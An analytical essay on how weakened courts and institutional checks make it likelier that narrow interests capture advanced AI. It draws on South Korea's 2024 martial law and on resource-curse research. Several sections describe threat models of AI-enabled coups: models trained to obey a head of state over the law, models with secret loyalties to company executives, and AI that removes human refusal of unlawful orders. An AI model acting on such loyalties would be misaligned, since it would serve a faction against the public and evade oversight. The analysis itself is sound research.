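# Weakened Rule of Law and the Capture of Advanced AI by Narrow Interests

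## What is capture of AI, and which checks stand against it?

AI is captured when a narrow interest controls how an AI system is built, who can access it, how it is used, or the rules that govern it. A narrow interest is a person, faction or firm that gains at the expense of the wider public that the system or policy ought to serve. For example, a security chief who uses a police force's AI search tool against his political rivals has captured it. A company does not capture AI merely by making a profit from a chatbot.

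Researchers and lawyers who worry about the capture of AI often argue that when a country's courts, legislatures, watchdogs and legal norms weaken, powerful AI becomes more likely to serve a small group instead of the public. Most of their vocabulary is older than AI. Legal philosophers supplied the idea of a law that binds rulers, and economists and political scientists supplied the idea of capture, which they applied to regulators and later to whole states.

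### Rule of law and rule by law

Under the rule of law, public, general rules bind everyone equally, including rulers, and independent courts can enforce them. A rule is general if it addresses a kind of conduct rather than a named person, and public if the people who must obey it can find and read it. Courts must be independent because otherwise an official who breaks a rule would in effect judge his own case.

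In the 1960s, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out eight formal requirements for the rule of law. Most later lists build on his, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016). Rules should be general, public, prospective (no punishing people under laws made afterwards), coherent, clear, stable and possible to obey, and officials should follow them. A government that publishes an admirable statute on AI surveillance and then ignores it fails the last requirement. Lawyers add procedural demands: an impartial hearing, a lawyer, a chance to confront the evidence, and reasons for the decision.

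Scholars have long disagreed about whether to add anything further to the definition. The British judge Tom Bingham thought that a state which savagely persecutes part of its people cannot count as observing the rule of law, however exact its statutes. The philosopher Joseph Raz replied to views of this kind that the rule of law is one virtue of a legal system among several, and that including democracy and human rights in it turns it into a whole social philosophy. The thinner definition suits the question here because it leaves out the absence of corruption, which many people who call for the rule of law have in mind. If the definition included it, "capture goes with a weak rule of law" would be true by definition, and no evidence could count for or against it.

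Under rule by law, rulers use law as a tool, but the law does not bind them. Imagine a government that passes a clear, public statute requiring AI companies to hand over users' conversations on request. It applies the statute exactly as written, but no court will hear a complaint against the ministry that makes the requests, so the law binds only the companies. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2019), in *Rule by Law*, thinks writers are too quick to scorn this arrangement, since a regime that follows legal rules at all has accepted a real constraint. He also treats rule by law as a matter of degree, which seems right. Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions, usually by elected leaders and often by formally legal steps. It moves a country along that scale.

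The older theory was about governments, and AI companies are not governments. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, addressed this gap in *The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025), which says that the rule of law requires control over power wherever it lies, "whether with public or private actors". Assessors who use the checklist now ask whether a country requires AI providers to assess risks and impacts, holds them responsible where appropriate when their systems malfunction, and has an independent body to oversee the use of AI.

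### What each check can do

An institutional check is a body or procedure that can block, expose or punish a misuse of power. Courts can suspend an order or strike down a programme, but only once somebody brings a case. Legislatures can refuse money for a surveillance system and question ministers and company executives under oath. Inspectors general (independent auditors inside US government departments) and the press can expose misuse, but neither can stop it alone. Elections can remove people from office, but they are slow and imprecise. Officials can also refuse to carry out orders, as when a soldier will not fire or a tax inspector will not open a political rival's file. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a study of how people, states, firms and AI systems constrain one another, also counts protest, civil disobedience and jury nullification (jurors acquitting in defiance of the law) among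 the people's checks on the state.

These checks depend on each other, so counting the ones a country has on paper does not show how well they work. *State Capture* (Saunders and Malone, 2025), a guide for the intergovernmental body International IDEA, describes a case from Sri Lanka, where the government refused in 2023 to release the money for local elections. The Supreme Court issued interim orders to get the vote held, and Parliament threatened to open an inquiry into the judges. The court then ruled that the failure to hold the elections had infringed constitutional rights, but the president refused to accept the ruling. Neither the orders nor the ruling had any effect, and the affair ended only when the presidency changed hands after the 2024 election.

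### From captured regulators to captured AI

Regulatory capture happens when an industry steers a regulator or rule that ought to govern it towards the industry's own interests. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a high standard for proving it. Anyone alleging capture must give an account of the public interest that evidence could disprove, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to cause much of it. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is not enough.

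In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against seeking repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, an early US federal regulator, because he expected such a commission to come to share the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter, which scholars have quoted ever since as proof of capture, shows only that one man with an interest in the matter predicted it. Much commentary on AI companies and their regulators also treats predictions of capture as proof that it has happened.

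The hard part of identifying capture is defining the public interest. Writing for the economics publication ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works well when a single agency departs from those statutes. It stops working when a narrow interest has captured the legislature or the courts, because that interest then influences the standard used to detect capture.

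That larger condition is state capture, in which private or factional interests shape a state's laws and decisions for their own benefit. *Seize the state, seize the day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) used the term for firms in post-communist economies that shaped the rules they operated under to their own advantage, at considerable social cost.

Capture of AI borrows from both ideas and takes three forms.

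**Capture of the rules** occurs when a narrow interest shapes the statutes, regulations or standards that govern AI. Something similar may have happened with coal in Indonesia, which requires producers to sell part of their output domestically at a set price. Saunders and Malone cite scholars who suspect that the industry influenced the penalties, which are so low that producers can easily break the rule. An AI law could likewise impose a strict duty to test but set a fine so small that developers could easily ignore it.

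**Capture of government use** occurs when officials use an AI system that the state runs for a public purpose to serve a private or factional one. For example, they might direct the tax agency's fraud-detection model to check the opposition's donors first. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that AI agents that enforce the law could give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls them.

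**Capture of the system itself.** A narrow interest can capture an AI system through its training or through access to it. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes two hypothetical cases. In one, the makers of military AI train it to obey a head of state rather than the law. In the other, models are secretly loyal to a few people at the company that built them. Either could help a small group seize power in an AI-enabled coup, using AI for work that once needed many willing people. Unequal access already exists, since companies run some models internally that they do not release.

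Ordinary training practice leaves room for this third form of capture. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, observe that developers mostly train their systems to follow policies that the companies write themselves, often opaquely and with little public input, whereas democracies ideally make laws through open and accountable procedures. A company can still write a policy in private that serves the public well, so this practice is not in itself capture. But an outsider would struggle to tell that policy from a self-serving one.

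The forms of capture also overlap. In a fictional story from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex AI captures a rule through the AI systems it supplies. Apex holds three of the nine seats on a government council and provides the council's AI advisers. When the president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's economic models predict a collapse, and the proposal fails.

### Firm, ruler or both

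Early work on state capture described private firms as captors who bought officials. R4D's *State Capture Matters*, which summarizes research on a new index of state capture, notes that many scholars now count state actors as possible captors too. Saunders and Malone give the example of Sri Lanka's Rajapaksa family, whose members served as president, prime minister and members of parliament after the 2019 elections. They add that analysts in 2022 described a conspiracy in South Africa in which collaborators inside and outside the state diverted public resources and also sought control of the political order to secure their future power.

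AI gives firms and rulers reasons to join forces, because firms have the models, chips and engineers, while rulers have the police, the procurement budget and the power to make or waive laws. A ruler who wants control over advanced AI has only a handful of companies to win over or coerce. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces, according to 2025 figures in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026.

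Firms and rulers can also restrain each other, which makes it hard to tell who is capturing the AI. If a company refuses a government's instructions about the use of its AI, the company's defenders will see the refusal as a check on government power. The government can answer that an unelected company is overriding elected officials. The definition of capture alone does not settle the dispute, which depends on what the law authorises, who gains, and whether the public loses.

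### Two versions of the claim

The weak version of the claim is that institutional decline makes capture somewhat more likely. In this version, AI is just one more valuable thing to capture, like coal or broadcasting licences. The weak version would be less plausible if countries whose courts and watchdogs had weakened later showed no more capture than similar countries whose institutions had held. It would also be less plausible if capture regularly came before the decline, since capture would then be the cause.

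*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) raises a more basic challenge. Drawing on the economic historian Karl Polanyi, it argues that modern democracies never held economic power to account. Their failure to do so "is the democratic state *working*", and to expect them to restrain AI companies is "simply delusional". If so, firms should capture AI about as often in healthy democracies as in ailing ones. The argument has less force for rulers, because stopping a president from misusing an agency's AI is the kind of thing courts in working democracies do. The weak version might well hold for rulers but not for firms.

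The strong version is that AI multiplies the harm done by a given decline. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* contains one reason to expect this: voters keep a government in line by threatening to remove it, rulers can push back by restricting speech, and AI may help the rulers more than the voters. But evidence that AI is dangerous isn't enough to establish the strong version. Suppose, for illustration, that misuse of power does 10 units of harm a year in a country with healthy institutions and 20 in one with weakened institutions, so decline adds 10. If advanced AI raises these figures to 30 and 40, both countries are worse off, but decline still adds 10 and the strong version is false. If it raises them to 30 and 70, decline adds 40 and the strong version is true.

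Several findings would count against it. Courts and elections might reverse the capture of AI at the same rate as older abuses. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts that outcome must explain why the mechanisms of correction fail. AI might also help the people who do the checking. 80,000 Hours concedes that commercial competition could keep capable models available to ordinary people and that AI could make government more transparent, in which case the gap between the two countries might shrink.

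In the last, bleaker case, advanced AI overwhelms healthy institutions almost as easily as weak ones, and the figures might be 70 and 80. Decline would again raise the figure by only 10, and the strong version would fail because good courts no longer made much difference.

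## Why would weaker checks make capture more likely?

The argument that weaker checks lead to captured AI has five premises:

1. Some of the people who can direct advanced AI would gain by turning it to private or factional ends.
2. The prospect of exposure and punishment holds some of them back, and weaker checks reduce that prospect.
3. Citizens and officials can stop the others by resisting together, which they do more readily when the law draws a clear line.
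4. Elected leaders can weaken the checks through small legal steps that never provoke joint resistance.
5. Large abuses of power have always needed many willing people, and advanced AI could replace them.

Premises 1 to 4 are not specific to AI. If they hold, they establish the weak version of the claim. The strong version, in which AI multiplies the harm, also depends on premise 5.

### Motive and deterrence

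Few people would deny that some ministers and company heads want more power than the rules allow them, but nobody knows how many would go as far as a coup. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the Oxford research centre Forethought, make no claim about how common such people are, but they think a power-seeker would most plausibly start out wanting something much more moderate. Tom Davidson gave a small example in August 2025, in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. He said that Elon Musk was altering the prompts of the chatbot Grok to make it promote political views that Musk liked. Everyday motives of this sort are enough for capture, so the premise that some leaders have a motive for it seems safe.

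Whether people act on such a motive depends partly on what they expect it to cost them. In the standard account of deterrence,

expected cost = chance of detection × chance of sanction once detected × penalty.

Suppose an interior minister is tempted to run his rivals' names through a police AI system. Auditors and journalists would expose him half the time, a court would convict him in 60% of those cases, and the sentence would be ten years. His expected punishment is 0.5 × 0.6 × 10, or three years in prison. The government then sacks the auditors and fills the courts with loyalists, so the chance of exposure drops to 25% and the chance of conviction after exposure to 20%. His expected punishment is now six months. Because the probabilities multiply, two moderate changes have cut the deterrent to a sixth, and parliament would have to raise the sentence to 60 years to restore it.

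The formula fits ordinary abuses better than attempts to seize power. Rebellion carries life imprisonment or the death penalty in South Korea, according to Newsday, yet President Yoon Suk Yeol still declared martial law in December 2024. A leader who succeeds in seizing power will usually control the courts afterwards, so he faces the penalty only if he fails, and courts deter him mainly by making failure likely.

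Courts can do more to deter the people under a leader than to deter the leader himself. In January 2026 a Seoul court sentenced Han Duck-soo, prime minister under former South Korean president Yoon Suk Yeol, to 23 years for his part in Yoon's declaration of martial law, eight years more than the special counsel had asked for, according to JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years* (2026). The Constitutional Court also removed the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, for carrying out orders from Yoon that he clearly knew were unlawful. Any Korean officer who receives such an order in future will have both cases in mind. If an order passes through twenty officers, each of them has a reason to weigh the risk of punishment. An AI system has no career or liberty to lose, so when it does the officers' work, the threat of punishment reaches only the people who built it or who give it orders.

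### Resisting together

A court has no troops to enforce its rulings, so a ruler who is willing to ignore them needs some other reason to obey. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, the political scientist Barry Weingast (1997) looked for that reason in citizens' ability to act together. In his model, a ruler needs the support of at least one of two groups of citizens to stay in power. An abuse fails if both groups resist it, but if only one does, that group suffers the abuse as well as the losses from resisting.

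Suppose two groups would each lose 3 from the abuse and 1 from resisting it. If both resist, they stop the abuse and each loses only 1. A group that resists alone loses 4, and a group that gives in loses 3. If *p* is the chance that the other group will join in, a group that resists loses *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4 on average, which is less than 3 only when *p* is above one third. Two groups that both hate the abuse may therefore put up with it because each doubts that the other will resist.

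The ruler can make resistance less likely by abusing only one group and sharing the proceeds with the other. The favoured group then has nothing to gain from resisting, unless it expects to be abused later. Weingast writes in his abstract that asymmetries of this general kind are hard for citizens to resolve in a decentralised way.

A clear legal limit helps because everyone can see when the ruler crosses it and knows that the others can see it too. That raises each group's estimate of *p*. Once a ruler expects joint resistance, it is in his own interest to respect the limit. Weingast calls such limits self-enforcing and argues that democratic stability depends on them.

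Soldiers face a similar problem during a coup. Davidson told AXRP, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, that the outcome of a military coup depends on who soldiers expect to win. Most side with the expected winner because they do not want to fight other soldiers from their own country. A minority can therefore prevail even when most soldiers would have opposed it had they known each other's views. According to Davidson and colleagues, 60 troops were enough to depose the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967.

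It is often unclear how the law applies to AI. Davidson thinks that a robot army that obeys only the president would plainly violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he is not confident that the text, which does not mention robot armies, rules one out. If that is right, people who wanted to resist such an army would first have to persuade each other that the president had broken the law.

### South Korea, December 2024

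South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, accusing the opposition parties of anti-state activities. The constitution lets the National Assembly demand an end to martial law, but enough lawmakers had to reach the building and vote before troops stopped them.

*The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) names several officers who slowed the operation down. Helicopters carrying the martial law troops needed Colonel Kim Moon-sang's approval to cross Seoul's airspace. He refused three times, including once at 22:46, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes late. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun was ordered to bring the lawmakers out, but he told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) reports that the commander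 of the 1st Airborne Brigade kept the live ammunition himself and ordered his men to avoid contact with civilians.

Other units had orders to seize the servers of the National Election Commission. Colonel Yoon Bi-na, legal director of the military's counterintelligence command, and all six of her colleagues in its legal office objected. Soldiers who did go to the commission stalled, and some ate instant noodles at a nearby convenience store, according to The Korea Times (2024). They took no servers. Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the Army's 1st Corps, advised that its orders were illegal, and the corps sent no troops, although other corps did. President Yoon himself phoned Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the intelligence service, about arresting politicians, and Hong did nothing.

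The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, sent officers to the Assembly as ordered, but did not cooperate with orders to arrest lawmakers there or to track down a list of politicians, journalists and judges. The court later removed him from office for sending the officers.

At 01:02 the Assembly voted to end Yoon's martial law, by 190 to 0 according to the encyclopedia entry *2024 South Korean martial law crisis*. Martial law was over by 04:30. Won writes that the soldiers fired no shots at citizens and that nobody was hurt.

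Parliament and the courts then took four months to remove him. A first impeachment motion failed because the ruling party boycotted the vote. After large protests, a second passed on 14 December with 204 of 300 members in favour (Diritti Comparati, *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*), only four more than the required two thirds. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court upheld all five grounds for impeachment, which Asia Times lists as the declaration, the first decree under it, the use of troops against the Assembly, the raid on the election commission and the orders to arrest politicians and judges. By February 2026 a criminal court had also found that Yoon intended to paralyse parliament, according to Verfassungsblog (2026).

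Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?* argues that the Assembly could not have passed its resolution if the helicopters had come 40 minutes earlier, the troops had crossed the bridge and the special forces had promptly dragged the lawmakers out. That seems plausible, but conscience was not the only obstacle. The Diplomat describes a badly planned operation in which field commanders received little beyond broad instructions such as "occupy the National Assembly". Colonel Kim said he closed the airspace because the request was unclear. An officer can use confusion as cover for disobedience, and outsiders may never learn how much of each there was. Asia News Network also observes that the generals tried to carry out most of the illegal orders, so the resistance came largely from the middle ranks.

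A similar case from 1952 helps test Weingast's account. According to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*, a South Korean president ignored the Assembly's resolution to lift martial law that year. The Assembly had the authority in both 1952 and 2024. The difference was how citizens, soldiers, police and officials responded to its decision, so a written limit is not enough.

This also complicates the premise about clear lines. If checks on power depend on shared expectations, courts may weaken because people have already stopped expecting anyone to defend them. Weak courts would then be partly a symptom of those lost expectations, and formal legal repairs alone would achieve little. South Korea's government seems to be working on both the law and the expectations. Asia News Network's *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* reports that the defence ministry plans to revise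 the law requiring soldiers to obey official orders, to give them a legal basis for challenging orders of doubtful legality.

### Small legal steps

Yoon's attempt was sudden and blatant, which made it unusually easy to recognise and resist. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, shows that such attempts had become rare. She counts five cases in the 1990s of a freely elected leader suspending the constitution outright, including Alberto Fujimori in Peru in 1992, but only one between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

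In their place she describes "executive aggrandizement", in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time. They do this through legislatures they control, referendums, new constitutional assemblies or friendly courts. Each change passes some kind of vote or is legally decreed by a freely elected official, so its supporters can present it as the will of the people.

Turkey is one example of how checks on a government can weaken. In 2004 the government of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan changed the penal code so that prosecutors could charge journalists for discussing subjects the state considered controversial. In 2010 voters approved two dozen constitutional amendments, and the president gained the power to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months the authorities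 had removed more than 3,000 sitting judges. Another law allowed the intelligence service to collect "all information, documents or data from any entity in Turkey" without a judge's permission. None of these laws mentions advanced AI, but a government that wanted to use AI against its opponents could use the last one to collect data on them, and there would be few independent judges to stop it.

In Ecuador, 82% of voters backed President Rafael Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly. The assembly then forced the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over lawmaking.

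A ruler who moves in small steps exploits the coordination problem in Weingast's game. A citizen who would march against closing parliament may not march against a new procedure for appointing judges, and will doubt that anyone else would. Haggard and Kaufman's *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021) examines sixteen cases and identifies incremental abuse as one of three causal mechanisms, alongside polarisation and the ruler's control of the legislature. They argue that it divides and disorients the opposition. By the time a step is shocking enough to unite people, the courts and newspapers that could have helped them may already be gone.

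This argument has limits. Bermeo reads the overall trend as a sign of democracy's slow progress, since leaders who once cancelled elections now feel obliged to win them. She also notes that some of the Turkish reforms weakened military and civilian elites whose own democratic credentials were poor. A change that removes a check can therefore have public support and some merit.

Leaders who weaken democratic checks in small steps do not always succeed. *Democracy in Trouble* pairs democracies that survived such leaders with similar ones that did not. The leaders used much the same tactics against the media, civil society and the judiciary, but in the countries that survived, they also made serious mistakes, including major policy blunders, and lost their positions as a result. If so, the quality of a country's institutions explains only part of the outcome, and luck and the leader's skill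 explain some of the rest. That is a little worrying because advanced AI might supply such leaders with strategic advice.

### What advanced AI would remove

A ruler who has captured the courts still needs people to carry out orders. Davidson and colleagues point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a wider workforce, any of whom may refuse. They regard human reluctance to follow illegal or unethical orders as a crucial check on power throughout history. They worry that AI which surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and cyber operations would make those people unnecessary, though they stress that this would take AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, when they wrote.

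An AI workforce has **singular loyalty** when it obeys one leader rather than the law or the institution. "AI-Enabled Coups" argues that this is not the default outcome and that public scrutiny would push towards AI that follows the law. But leaders have formal authority and an interest in obedient systems, and the right behaviour is hard to specify. In one of the paper's scenarios, a military trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In another, a popular president demands government AI that puts his directives first and checks only minimally for legality. Officials resign in protest, but the courts let him proceed, partly because he pressures them. An independent court might have stopped the plan in public before anyone switched the system on.

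An AI with a **secret loyalty** appears to serve the official purpose of the institution that uses it, while it advances the interests of someone else, most probably an executive at the company that built it. According to the report, it would have been very hard to give a prominent model a secret loyalty in 2025 without anyone noticing, and detection may improve along with concealment. The danger grows if one company is so far ahead that no outside auditor can properly examine its systems. Courts and voters can do little about a loyalty they do not know exists, so the relevant checks are technical auditors with real access and employees who are free to speak.

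**Exclusive access** means that a few people can use capabilities that everyone else lacks. This could happen if rising costs reduce the number of leading developers, governments merge projects for security reasons, or executives keep the strongest systems for internal use. The paper also lists opposing trends, which it considers weaker overall. More organisations were training near-frontier models than before 2020, and later developers could often match an older model's performance cheaply.

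The three factors reinforce one another. If a company's research is done by AI systems that obey only its head, there are fewer human colleagues who might notice a hidden loyalty in the next generation of models. A head of state with exclusive access to good strategic advice could use it to overcome objections to obedient military systems.

Anyone who makes an AI secretly loyal to them takes extra risks. Davidson told AXRP that tests on stored copies of the model could reveal the loyalty years later. The company would also have to be confident that the system was loyal to it and not just pretending. A president who demands openly loyal AI has less to hide, because he can claim that he is entitled to it. So the condition of courts and legislatures probably matters more for capture by rulers than by firms.

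Davidson and colleagues give no overall probability, but they call the risk significant if nobody acts and believe that countermeasures could make it very low. When AXRP's host asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup was in the United States, he said 10% and called the number "very made up". He thought several conditions were fairly likely, such as very few companies building superintelligent systems, and others less likely, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the plan then working. He suggested two steps of about 40% each, which multiply to 16%, and added that the figure should perhaps be higher because either a company or a government might make the attempt. Show notes to another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, give his estimate as 10% over the next 30 years.

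These figures are one informed person's guesses and cannot show how much weaker checks add to the risk, though Davidson does think they add to it. He thinks the risk of a further seizure of power from the top is very large in China and Russia, because their leaders have already completed at least half of the steps.

Suppose that machines had carried out Yoon's orders in South Korea. An automated air traffic system would have answered the helicopters' request in seconds. It might have refused as firmly as Colonel Kim did if its rules required every flight to state its purpose, but if they put the president's orders first, the troops would have landed at about 23:00. Machines would not have stalled by stopping to eat noodles, as some troops did. Field commanders could use the vagueness of "occupy the National Assembly" as an excuse to hold back, whereas a capable AI planner could have filled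 in the missing details. A single AI legal adviser, used by every unit, would have given all of them the same opinion.

Machines might also have done better than the officers. If every system had followed the law over the president, the operation could have stopped at 22:27 without depending on anyone's courage. Records of the orders might have helped prosecutors if they were outside Yoon's control. But dozens of people could each refuse Yoon's orders that night, and a single AI system removes that variety of responses.

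### A worked illustration

Losing that variety can make an unlawful order more likely to be carried out. Suppose the order needs 20 officers, and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If one AI model does all the work instead and also has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance of compliance is 90%.

Courts or watchdogs then have a chance to stop the order. Strong ones succeed 60% of the time and weak ones 10%, so an order that everyone obeys goes through 40% of the time when they are strong and 90% when they are weak.

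| Who carries out the order | Chance of full compliance | Success with strong checks | Success with weak checks | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 officers | 12% | 5% | 11% | 6 points |
| One AI model | 90% | 36% | 81% | 45 points |

Out of 100 such orders, weaker checks let through about 6 more when officers do the work and 45 more when the AI model does. The proportional increase is the same in both rows, a factor of 2.25 (90% divided by 40%), so AI adds nothing to the effect of institutional decline in proportional terms. The absolute increase is the better guide to harm, since people suffer from the orders that succeed, and by that measure the illustration supports the strong version of the claim.

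Weaker checks also reduce deterrence. A leader might be willing to give the order only if he thinks it more likely than not to succeed. He would never give it to the officers, and he would give it to the AI model only after the checks had weakened.

The table also shows that the order succeeds 36% of the time with AI and strong checks, compared with 11% with officers and weak checks. On these numbers, replacing the officers with AI raises the order's chance of success more than weakening the checks does.

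These results depend on some doubtful assumptions. In the illustration, all 20 officers must comply. If any 15 would be enough, the chance of finding them is about 99%, and the order succeeds about 40% of the time with strong checks and 89% with weak ones. The officers then offer slightly less protection than the AI model. Small forces have carried out successful coups, which suggests that plotters can often do without the people who refuse. In Seoul, however, one colonel's refusals delayed the helicopters by 40 minutes. Real operations probably fall between these extremes.

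Independence matters just as much. If Singh is right that soldiers watch one another and join the likely winner, their choices are linked. In the extreme case, 20 officers who all follow the same lead would comply 90% of the time, just as a single officer would. The AI calculation already assumes linked choices, since one decision settles the matter for every copy of the model. Splitting the work between two models from different developers, each with its own independent 10% chance of refusing, would lower full compliance only to 81%. It would take 20 such models to match 20 independent officers.

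The example assumes equal refusal rates to isolate the effect of group size, but nobody has shown that a real model would refuse as often as an officer. A model that refused unlawful orders 88% of the time would give the same protection as the whole group of officers. If it never refused, the order would succeed 40% of the time with strong checks and 90% with weak ones.

The most important assumption may be that strong checks work equally well whoever carries out the order. The events in Seoul suggest they don't, because the officers' delays gave the Assembly time to vote. If machines acted so fast that strong courts and watchdogs stopped them only 20% of the time, the order would succeed 72% of the time with strong checks and 81% with weak ones. Weakening the checks would then raise the order's chance of success by only 9 points instead of 45, not much more than the 6 points it adds with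 human officers.

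## What do statistical studies show about institutions and capture?

The percentages in the illustration of the 20 officers are not based on data, so they cannot show how much institutions matter in practice. Advanced AI is also too new for anyone to compare how countries with strong and weak courts have fared with it over decades. Economists can make that comparison for natural resources, the best-studied case of sudden wealth arriving in countries with weak institutions. They have also begun to study AI directly, through the facial recognition and other surveillance systems that governments buy.

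### Oil, copper and institutions

Between 1965 and 1990, countries that depended on exports of natural resources tended to grow more slowly than others, a pattern that economists call the resource curse. But resource-rich countries differed enormously. Nigeria and Zambia did badly, while Norway and Botswana did well. *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) argues that the quality of a country's institutions explains the difference.

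In their model, an entrepreneur can either run a business or become a "grabber", who pursues a share of the resource money, for instance by cultivating the minister who hands out oil licences. Institutions determine how well grabbing pays. Let λ be the resource income that a producer receives for every dollar that a grabber receives. If λ is 0, grabbers take everything, and if it is 1, grabbing brings no advantage. Everyone sticks to production as long as

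λ ≥ R / (R + P),

where R is the country's total resource income and P is the total profit from production when everyone produces. Suppose R is 20 and P is 80. Producers then need at least 20 cents for every dollar that a grabber gets. If a new oil field raises R to 80, they need 50 cents. Institutions that coped with the small prize may fail with the large one, although nothing about them has changed. If advanced AI is a bigger prize than oil, courts and watchdogs that look adequate today might not be.

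Where institutions are weak, a new oil field can make a country poorer. Each entrepreneur who leaves his business to grab oil money shrinks the market for the remaining businesses, which gives their owners more reason to do the same.

Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on 87 countries. They tried to explain each country's average annual growth per person from 1965 to 1990 by its initial income, openness to trade, investment, resource exports as a share of national income in 1970, and institutional quality. The last is an index from 0 to 1 that averages ratings of the rule of law, the bureaucracy, corruption, the risk of expropriation and the risk that the government will repudiate contracts. They also included an interaction term, resource exports multiplied by institutional quality, which lets the effect of resources differ between well-run and badly run countries. They estimated that

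effect of resources on growth = −14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality.

If institutions made no difference to the resource curse, an interaction at least this strong would turn up by chance about 2% of the time. The formula gives the effect of resource exports rising from zero to the size of the whole economy, so a tenth of that effect is easier to interpret. The table applies the formula to four countries, using scores from the paper's appendix.

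| Country | Institutional quality | Resource exports, 1970 (share of national income) | Effect of 10 more points of resource exports on annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 0.31 | 14% | −0.96 points |
| Zambia | 0.41 | 54% | −0.80 points |
| Botswana | 0.70 | 5% | −0.36 points |
| Norway | 0.96 | 10% | +0.04 points |

Losing 0.96 percentage points of growth a year for 25 years would leave Nigerians about a fifth poorer than they would otherwise have been. The effect for Norway is practically zero. The curse disappears at a score of 0.93 (14.34 divided by 15.40), which 15 of the 87 countries reached.

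That threshold is less reliable than it looks. Botswana, often cited as a country that escaped the resource curse, falls well below it. When Mehlum and colleagues counted only minerals, which are easier to loot than farmland, the threshold fell to 0.60, and Botswana was above it. When they left out Africa, the threshold rose to 0.99, and the interaction was no longer significant at the 5% level.

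An appendix repeats the analysis for 71 countries, replacing the broader index with a rule-of-law score from 0 to 6. Mehlum and colleagues treat the result as confirmation, and the curse does weaken as the score improves. But the estimated effect is −16.36 + 1.96 × score, so raising the score from 0 to 6 shrinks the curse by nearly three quarters, to −4.6, without eliminating it. The scores also date from 1982, midway through the growth period they are used to explain, so growth may have influenced them.

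The outcome in all these regressions is economic growth, and Mehlum and colleagues infer the grabbing from growth rates. But a country can grow quickly while a ruling family takes most of the proceeds.

### Doubts about the curse

Resource exports as a share of national income is an awkward measure because bad institutions can raise the share by shrinking the economy. Two countries might each export $10 billion of oil a year. One has reliable courts, attracts investors and builds an economy of $200 billion, so its resource share is 5%. The other frightens investors away and has an economy of $20 billion, so its share is 50%. A regression would link the high share with poverty, even though both countries export the same amount of oil and bad institutions made the second one poor.

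Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2008) pressed this objection in *The resource curse revisited and revised*. They separated resource dependence (the export share) from resource abundance (the value of resources in the ground). The abstract of their working paper of the same title reports that institutions help determine dependence, that dependence does not affect growth, and that abundance improves both growth and institutions. It calls the curse a red herring, while the published article says only that it "may be" one.

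In *The Pungent Smell of "Red Herrings"*, van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010) found faults in Brunnschweiler and Bulte's evidence. The World Bank's figures for underground wealth in 2000 were not really independent measurements, because the Bank had assumed that every deposit would last 20 years, which amounts to multiplying current resource income by 18.3. Brunnschweiler and Bulte had also accidentally used incomes that were not adjusted for inflation. After correcting these and other faults, van der Ploeg and Poelhekke found neither a curse nor a blessing on average. Resource income seemed to help stable countries, but it made volatile countries more volatile and so harmed their growth indirectly.

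Measuring reserves directly does not solve this problem either. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, points out that well-run countries may have searched harder for minerals and found more of them. Good government would then make resources look more beneficial than they are.

So there may be no resource curse on average. That weakens the argument about institutions only a little, since Mehlum and colleagues were trying to explain why countries differ. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke's split between stable and volatile countries somewhat resembles the one Mehlum and colleagues found, but stability is a poor proxy for the rule of law because a dictatorship can be very stable.

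Researchers also dispute whether resource wealth weakens institutions at all. Many political scientists thought that oil keeps dictators in power. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that the usual studies compare countries that differ in many ways besides oil, as Venezuela and Denmark do. It is safer to compare Venezuela with itself before and after its oil boom. Statisticians do this for many countries at once with "country fixed effects", which remove whatever is permanently different about each country. Haber and Menaldo applied the method to data from 1800 to 2006 and, according to a reply by Andersen and Ross, found no evidence that resource wealth fuels authoritarianism.

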